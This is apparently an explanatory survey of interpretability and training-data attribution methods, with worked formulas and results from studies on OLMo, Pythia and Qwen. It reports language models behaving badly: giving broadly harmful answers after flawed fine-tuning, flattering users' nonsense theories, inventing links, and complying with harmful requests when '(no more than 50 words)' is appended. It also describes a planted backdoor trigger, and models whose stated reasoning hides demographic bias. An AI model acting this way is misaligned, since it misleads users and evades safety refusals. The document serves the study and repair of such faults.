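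Another limit is that the method learns only from the network's mistakes on the audit set, so it has little to learn from if there are few. Vitry and colleagues also acknowledge that it performs much worse than methods that retrain with group labels. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, though the Waterbirds figure is for a larger network.

### Sparse autoencoders

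Ten directions per class are too few for a language model, whose activations have to represent everything a text might be about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a much larger dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation vector $x$:

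$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

The $v_i$ are the features, each of length 1, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Training on about 2 billion pieces of text minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of their strengths to zero. Suppose $x = (3,\ 4)$, $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains $(1,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The first two features together reproduce $x$ exactly with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third reproduces $x$ alone with a strength of 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the experiment, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A pattern that occurs often is therefore likely to get its own feature.

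The formula doesn't guarantee that people will understand the features. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate, from 0 to 100, how understandable they were. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. The features that mattered most in the experiment described next averaged 81.5. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and no feature would represent a cue that the model encodes only in this remainder.

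### Professors and nurses

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. This is a harder case than Waterbirds, which contained a few exceptions. Because gender and occupation predict the label equally well in every example, reweighting the training data could not separate them, and a test set from the same source would not reveal a problem.

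The team's method, called SHIFT, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's answers, by calculating how the loss would change if that feature were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the team used an approximation based on Integrated Gradients. It selected 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each selected feature, by reading the texts in which it is strongest and the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
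3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still switched off. They then tested everything on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in both occupations:

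| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to 20 chosen keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An agreement of 50% means the answers carry no information about gender. The keyword classifier is a kind of concept bottleneck model that uses only the text's similarity to words like "hospital" and "tenure". After retraining, SHIFT did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a gender label or a biography of a male nurse.

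The autoencoder was essential to this. When the team tried to interpret ordinary neurons instead, it could interpret almost none and gave up. Even when the team used the balanced set to help identify the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender cue, removing them raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

SHIFT is good evidence that a person can repair a model by inspecting its features. Marks and colleagues stress that in principle the method works without knowing the cue in advance, but they did know it, because they had built the training set around gender. Judging which features to remove was also fairly easy, since a feature for "she" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for asthma in the pneumonia records would look relevant, and a person following the same steps would probably keep it.

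Two later evaluations leave open how well people make these judgements, because neither tests whether a person would recognise a cue they did not expect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the general autoencoders with ones specialised in rare concepts, and reports that worst-group accuracy on the biographies rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. But it chose which features to remove by measuring their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, instead of asking people. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with CircuitLasso, which trains a sparse linear classifier on the autoencoder features. CircuitLasso needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, especially for large models.

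### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Companies already use large language models to screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several models by giving them real résumés from the information technology sector and changing only the names, which signalled race and gender. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With short, simple prompts, these instructions worked, and the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

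The gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just "yes" or "no". These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

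Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which was one possible cause. They did not identify which training data, if any, was responsible.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name's demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them. Reading the stated reasons would not have revealed the bias, so a model's own account of a decision is a poor substitute for examining how the decision depends on the input.

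To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender in the open models. They ran each model on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, such as texts about White people and texts about Black people. After adjusting for the normal variation of each activation, they scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction $u$. They also calculated the midpoint $m$ between the two groups along this direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation vector $a$ to the midpoint:

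$$a' = a - (a \cdot u - m)\,u$$

If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, the method sets every vector's value along it to 3, the midpoint. It makes this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text. Setting the value to zero made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, probably because zero was far from the values that occur in normal use.

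The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group of a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The four open models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by changing names and counting interviews. Looking inside the models helped only with the repair. The internal edit requires access to a model's activations, so they could not apply it to the commercial models. Their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and they considered only two races and two genders, so the gaps in actual hiring could be quite different in size.

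### Features behind bad answers

Fine-tuning on a small amount of flawed data can change a language model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that data. Researchers at OpenAI studied a model that was fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and then began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In earlier work, they had compared the model's autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. This comparison requires both versions of the model, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the bad answers.

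Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that needs only the faulty model. They gave it the same prompt repeatedly until they had both a bad and an acceptable answer, and collected 35 such pairs. For each answer, they estimated how much every feature had contributed to it. Let $a$ be the activations at one position in the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many other prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a$. The contribution of the feature is

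$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This contribution approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average strength. It is large only if the feature is unusually active and the answer depends on it. Suppose a feature is 3 above its average and $g \cdot d_i$ is $-0.2$ for the bad answer and $-0.05$ for the acceptable one. The contributions are 0.6 and 0.15, and the relevant quantity is their difference, 0.45. A feature that helps the model write grammatical English contributes about equally to both answers, so the difference is close to zero.

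Like gradient times input, the formula can fail when the output has levelled off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used it only to choose 100 features from autoencoders that typically have about 2 million. They then tested each feature by steering, which means adding or subtracting its direction while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the results, with random features as a baseline. Many of the 100 features made the faulty model behave better when suppressed, or made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse when strengthened. Selecting features by their change in activation instead produced fewer that had these effects.

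Using 148 pairs of answers, the team repeated the procedure with a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it increased harmful answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature tested. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the team named it the "provocative" feature.

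The method produced a new finding, since nobody seems to have expected the two faults to share a feature. It did not uncover the bad answers, because it starts from answers someone has already recognised as bad. The feature also gives little idea of what was wrong with the data. A builder who knew only that a "provocative" feature was involved would have no reason to look for false health advice, and would need a separate method to trace the behaviour back to training examples.

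### Labels as hypotheses

A common objection to such explanations is that a feature's name is a guess based on a limited number of examples. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described what a text was about, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Labels from language models can be just as misleading. GPT-5 described the texts that most strongly activated the "provocative" feature as long-form political argumentation. An auditor with only that label might have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to either fault. The more useful name came partly from what the model wrote when Dupre la Tour and Mossing strengthened the feature.

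The best reply to this objection is intervention, which can show that a label is wrong. If 55 features represent gender and other irrelevant matters, removing them should make a classifier's answers depend less on gender without destroying its ability to recognise nurses. Removing them had this effect in the experiment with biographies. Controls with random features or concepts help to rule out that any disturbance of the network would have done the same.

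But an intervention can succeed even if the label is wrong or incomplete. Removing concepts from the CelebA networks improved accuracy for the worst group, though it remained unclear what the concepts represented. Removing 55 features together also does not confirm the label of each one. Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but the feature may have been inactive when the model produced that behaviour without steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore combine steering with an estimate of what each feature contributed to the original answers.

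A label is more convincing if it also predicts what happens with inputs that weren't used to choose it. For example, Karvonen and Marks derived their race direction from artificial scenarios that identified people's race explicitly or through their names. Intervening on this direction also removed most of the gap between résumés that differed only in the college they mentioned, which would not have happened if the direction represented only a set of names.

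## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it

A builder who learns that a "provocative" feature causes a model's bad answers still does not know which training examples to correct. Training data attribution is the attempt to identify them by estimating how the behaviour would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data.

The direct way to test how a training example affects a behaviour is leave-one-out retraining. This involves removing the example, training the model again and measuring the behaviour. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that this gives exact answers but takes far too much computation for large models. Testing every example in a dataset of 260,000 would require 260,000 further training runs.

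### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard derivation. It begins with the average loss $\hat R(\theta)$ over all $N$ examples and adds the loss $L(z, \theta)$ of one example $z$ a second time, with a small weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_\theta \big[\hat R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)\big]$$

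Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it. At the minimum the gradient is zero. If $\epsilon$ changes slightly, the weights $\hat\theta$ must move just enough to keep it at zero, so

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

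The Hessian $H$ is a matrix that gives the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. In directions where the loss curves steeply, moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other examples, so one example can move them only a little.

The last step is to multiply this movement by the effect of the weights on the behaviour. Let $\phi$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on a harmful answer. The influence of the example is then

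$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The first factor is the test gradient and the last is the training gradient.

A model with a single weight shows how good the estimate can be. Suppose it outputs that weight for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. The best weight is then the average of the targets. If ten targets average 3 and one of them is 12, the Hessian is 1 and the training gradient for that example is $3 - 12 = -9$. The formula predicts that removing the example will change the weight by $-0.9$. The other nine targets average 2, so the true change is $-1$. With 100,000 examples, the same calculation would be off by about 0.001%.

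The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of neural networks, so influence scores are better for choosing which training examples to investigate than for proving that those examples caused the behaviour. Proving that still requires retraining the model without them.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Kowal and colleagues therefore use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles each layer separately. It approximates a layer's part of the Hessian by combining two smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries,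 while the two small ones have 32 million between them. A correction then re-estimates the curvature along the directions the small tables define.

Kowal and colleagues estimated the tables from 5,000 training examples and added a small constant to the curvature to keep nearly flat directions from producing very large scores. The method still needs a gradient for every training example. TRAK, another method, saves space by projecting each gradient onto a much smaller set of random directions. According to *Concept-TRAK*, a builder can then store the shortened gradients and reuse them for other behaviours.

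### From one answer to a concept

Influence functions also tend to pick out examples that share words with the test answer rather than its meaning. Kowal and colleagues cite experiments in which simple keyword matching did as well as influence methods at finding the training texts behind a fact. In their own example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws, and the influence function favoured groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food.

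To fix this, they use a concept direction $v$ instead of one answer. They set $\phi(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta)$, where $a$ is the model's activations at one layer, and keep the rest of the formula unchanged. With a direction for "evil", the top groups for the revenge example concerned criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Leaving out the Hessian and making some further simplifications produces two much cheaper scores. For a training prompt $x$ with target answer $y$, the projection difference compares the target with the answer $y'$ that the model already gives:

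$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

The vector filter is just $v \cdot a(x, y)$. Suppose a training answer scores 5 on the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer scores 1, the difference is 4, and training on the example should push the model towards "evil". If the model's own answer already scores 5, there is nothing left to learn and the difference is 0. The vector filter gives 5 in both cases. Its advantage is speed, because the model does not have to write any answers:

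| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The first two times do not include computing the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered the score, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets.

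The ranking could also be used to strengthen the harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on all the insecure-code data gave a score of about 1, while fine-tuning on only the examples the methods ranked most influential gave about 10. A few examples can therefore carry most of the harmful signal, and the rest of the data can hide it by diluting it.

The scores that take little compute worked well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable otherwise, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths solutions. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient methods when the training data is very different from the behaviour of interest.

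The vector filter, the method that takes the least compute, worked best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the filter ranked as safest gave the same score for following instructions and an "evil" score of 0.8. That is an improvement of only 1.5 points on a scale of 100, because the full dataset had done little damage.

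Unlike all these tests, one small experiment by Kowal and colleagues did not begin with a named trait. They planted a secret trigger in a story-writing model with 33 million weights and looked for features that had appeared only because of the poisoned training. When they ranked the training examples by these features, the poisoned ones came out far above the others, although the method had no information about the trigger. It did need the model from before the poisoning for comparison.

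### How a word limit undid a refusal

Attribution has also helped with faults that nobody planted. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions that Anthropic's model Claude was hallucinating information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI, and that Anthropic traced the fault to particular datasets.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a case in much more detail. The model was OLMo 2, whose developers published its preference data and several intermediate versions. Before preference training, the 7-billion-weight version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but when the request ended with the harmless phrase "(no more than 50 words)", it complied in 95 of 100 attempts, compared with none before preference training. The effect was even stronger in the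 32-billion-weight version.

Goodfire came across the pattern in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. To trace it, the researchers took these steps:

1. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that OLMo 2 answered only after preference training and only with the formatting instruction.
2. For each request, they took the average activations for the compliant answer and subtracted those for the refusal. The mean of these 150 differences gave a direction $b$ for the behaviour.
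3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, giving a difference $d_i$.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_i$, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and $-1$ if they are opposed:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

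All the activations came from the model before preference training. Adding $b$ to that model's activations as it generated text made it comply with harmful requests, but again only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, so $b$ had captured that specific fault.

The top-ranked pairs came from requests for offensive or explicit texts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In each pair, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Several language models had answered each prompt, and GPT-4o, rather than a person, had graded the answers. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily have marked down a refusal.

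The researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference training and measured how often the model complied with 120 real requests of this kind:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four suspect models | 84% |

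Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics, and both removing and swapping made it refuse harmless requests a little more often. The first row is the best evidence that the method had found a cause, because it shows a direct test of the counterfactual on 8% of the data. The second is harder to interpret because swapping the labels gives the model thousands of new examples that teach it to refuse, which might reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had not caused them.

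Goodfire compared its ranking with a gradient method and with a language model that graded the toxicity of each answer. Its ranking did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better at the smallest number of removals tested. Scoring the whole dataset with Goodfire's method cost about \$30, not counting the work of constructing the direction, compared with \$320 for the gradient method and \$500 for the language model.

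The tracing started from a fault someone had noticed in conversations. Goodfire also tried to find faults without a known fault to start from, by grouping random prompts and preference pairs with similar differences in activations. One group showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests. But that group mixed requests with and without formatting instructions, and Goodfire does not claim that the grouping would have uncovered the role of the word limit.

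### Predicting what the data will teach

The same company, Goodfire, has since tried to find such faults before training. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that examines a preference dataset and predicts which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product it sells, so it has a commercial interest in these results. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

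They start from a known result about the model that preference training aims for. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $r$ is the reward for the answer, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reward is a single number that combines everything the preferred answers have in common. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the preferences add 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a web link. An answer with a link then becomes $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without one, whether or not anybody meant to encourage links.

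To find such patterns, Bhalla and colleagues ran the preference pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that they had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. The pairs came from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000. A sparse autoencoder recorded which features were active in each answer. The team combined related features into groups and sorted the pairs by what their answers were about, ignoring which answer was the preferred one. For a set of pairs $B_k$ and a feature group $m$, they calculated

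$$\Delta_{k,m} = \underset{i \in B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m} \;-\; \underset{i \notin B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m}$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer of pair $i$ and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Suppose $B_k$ contains dangerous requests and $m$ is a single feature for refusing. If the feature appears only in the preferred answer for 10% of these pairs and only in the rejected answer for 40%, the first mean is $-0.3$. If the mean for all other pairs is 0, the method predicts that training will weaken refusals of dangerous requests. Subtracting the second mean removes patterns that run through the whole dataset, such as longer preferred answers.

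Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and compared the predictions with the actual changes in its answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from particular kinds of prompt and is better suited to rare behaviours. Its $R^2$ was 0.58, partly because many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

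The figure of 0.9 is impressive, but it covers only behaviours that the autoencoder features represent, because the team used those features for both the predictions and the measured changes. The prompts for the comparison also came from Dolci, and a model could behave differently with other prompts.

### Faults in a carefully made dataset

The faults that the method found in Dolci are more persuasive than the $R^2$. Many preferred answers complied with harmful requests, often because the prompt presented the requests as fiction. Standard safety tests confirmed that preference training on this data made models more likely to comply. Goodfire had also expected the training to make the model flatter users more, but tests showed almost no overall change. The method found that flattery increased only when users presented nonsensical theories of physics, which the model praised.

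After training, the model also added many more links to its answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. In the strangest group, which few people would think to test for, the preferred answers were detailed stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, while the rejected answers were polite refusals.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the model from learning these behaviours. The most successful for harmful requests was reward shaping, which subtracts an unwanted concept from the reward:

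$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. A negative $\lambda$ rewards the concept instead. The team rewarded refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, which made the models safer while keeping much of the benefit of preference training.

The narrower faults were much harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove the praise for bad physics, the strange stories, the invented links and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Preference training still made the strange stories more common after the team removed the story examples from the preference data. The earlier fine-tuning data contained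 a larger group of similar stories, so the model had probably learned to write them before preference training began.

Overlapping concepts are another difficulty. When the team tried to stop the model from overusing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, usually became rarer too. That may be welcome with formatting, but it would be a problem if reducing flattery also made a model less polite.

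### Planted goblins and real ones

Bhalla and colleagues also tested their repairs on faults they had planted. In the best-known example, they rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning answers to mention goblins. For 5% of the prompts, they also created preference pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Four changes to the data or the training greatly reduced these mentions.

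The goblin test in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is evidence that Goodfire can fix a known fault, but not that it can find one, although Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The team calculated the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so it already knew what was wrong before it began the repair.

A planted fault may also be easier or harder to detect than a natural one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easy it is to interpret a model with a planted behaviour depends on how experimenters planted it. For one behaviour, generating the training data differently made the models consistently harder to interpret and changed which training method left the clearest traces.

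Goodfire chose goblins because they had been a real problem for OpenAI. In late April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained that from GPT-5.1 onwards, its models had increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. No test score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, so nothing had pointed to a particular change. According to The Deep Feed (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched.

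The cause was the training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to answers with creature metaphors. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, from The Decoder, reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. The habit had spread to the other personalities through a feedback loop. The Deep Feed explains that the affected answers were included in later fine-tuning data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the faulty reward.

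Predictive debugging should catch this kind of fault, a harmless-looking pattern in the rewards that nobody intended. But the clue connecting the goblins to the Nerdy personality came from counting words in the model's output, which requires no access to its activations.

### When removing the suspects changes nothing

If a small set of examples teaches a behaviour, removing them should remove the behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this in 2026 with OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, and the prediction mostly failed.

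They first checked that their methods worked on a fault with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. Each method then selected 6,000 examples to remove before retraining:

| Method of selection | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
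|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The probe is a linear classifier that separates the activations for answers with and without the behaviour. The judge reads and grades each document without access to the model, but it beat every method that used the model's internals. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it selected left twice as many harmful answers as removing those the activation method selected, so some bad examples evidently do much more damage than others.

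Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that appear when OLMo 3 learns to act as an assistant. These include using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents with the same methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing the same number of documents at random.

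The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contain such wording. Removing 10% should have been more than enough, yet the model still used the phrase as often as before. Rosser and Lee also deleted all the bold markers from the training documents, but the retrained model used bold text in just as many answers.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning often elicits traits instead of teaching them. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had trained on a large amount of mathematics, code and instruction data, including conversations with assistants. It may have learned a whole assistant character that includes these habits. Any fine-tuning that brings out the character would then bring out all the habits, and no particular document would be responsible.

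Two further experiments support this. In the first, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, some less strongly, but refusals did not increase. Refusals returned when the coding problems were mixed with the documents that their methods had linked to refusal. In the second experiment, they took the model as it was before fine-tuning and made it begin its reasoning with "Okay,", which is enough to nudge it towards acting as an assistant. This removed most of the difference from the fine-tuned model for several behaviours, but not for refusals.

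This explanation does not account for validating feelings. The model seems to have learned that behaviour during fine-tuning, but removing the suspected documents still had no effect on it. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that the signal for some behaviours could instead be spread thinly over all the documents. Their methods would then fail because there would be no small set of examples to find.

The experiment was also small. To save computing time, Rosser and Lee used 1% of the fine-tuning data and trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their version gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Some of the differences they measured may reflect how well a model could hold a conversation. Full-scale training might also leave more for a filter to remove.

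Even so, the result fits the other studies better than it first appears to. Refusals were the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter out, and changing the data or the reward also had a large effect on refusals in OLMo 2 and in the models trained on Dolci. The strange stories survived filtering much as the bold text did, and the model had probably learned that habit at an earlier stage too. A builder who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting examples therefore needs to know when the model learned it. None of the rankings shows this, because each covers data from only one stage of training.

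## Whether explanations find faults that nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can use an explanation to confirm it. Discovering the tag without any prior suspicion is harder, but the third premise of the argument for insight requires it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) observe that many reported successes involve cues the researchers already knew or suspected. They tested explanations in cases where the auditor does not know the cue.

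### Confirming and discovering

To confirm a suspicion, the auditor must already have a cue in mind, because the choice of inputs depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues advise making attribution maps for pictures that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue goes with. With TCAV, the auditor has to supply examples of the cue and test them against that class. With a ranking of training examples, the auditor starts from a picture with the cue and checks whether the top-ranked training pictures also contain it.

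The team's example of discovery is an engineer who receives a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, ready for use in a hospital. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag. To find out, the engineer has to look at an X-ray where the tag affects the grade, and the explanation has to show that effect. Even then, the engineer might dismiss the marked corner as noise.

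### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays with arthritis grades, and photographs of ten breeds of dog. They planted a cue in one class of each training set, which was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty class.

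A network doesn't necessarily use a cue just because it is there, so the team measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network gives to a clean picture $x$, $x + c$ the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ the class that the cue goes with:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty. Its score is then 0.9. The team counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as healthy if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The score can be calculated from altered pictures without an explanation method, but only by someone who knows the cue.

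The team then made attribution maps with four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of a picture. They compared the maps using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one, and above 0.75 a strong one.

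| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Faulty network's map of a picture with the cue, and an ideal map marking only the cue | The method reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and healthy networks' maps of the same clean picture | The auditor gets no warning |
| False alarm | Faulty and healthy networks' maps of the same picture with the cue | The healthy network looks faulty |

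A variant of the false alarm measure compares the healthy network's map directly with the ideal one.

### Maps with and without the tag

The hand X-rays with the tag gave these average values:

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | Healthy network and ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
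| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

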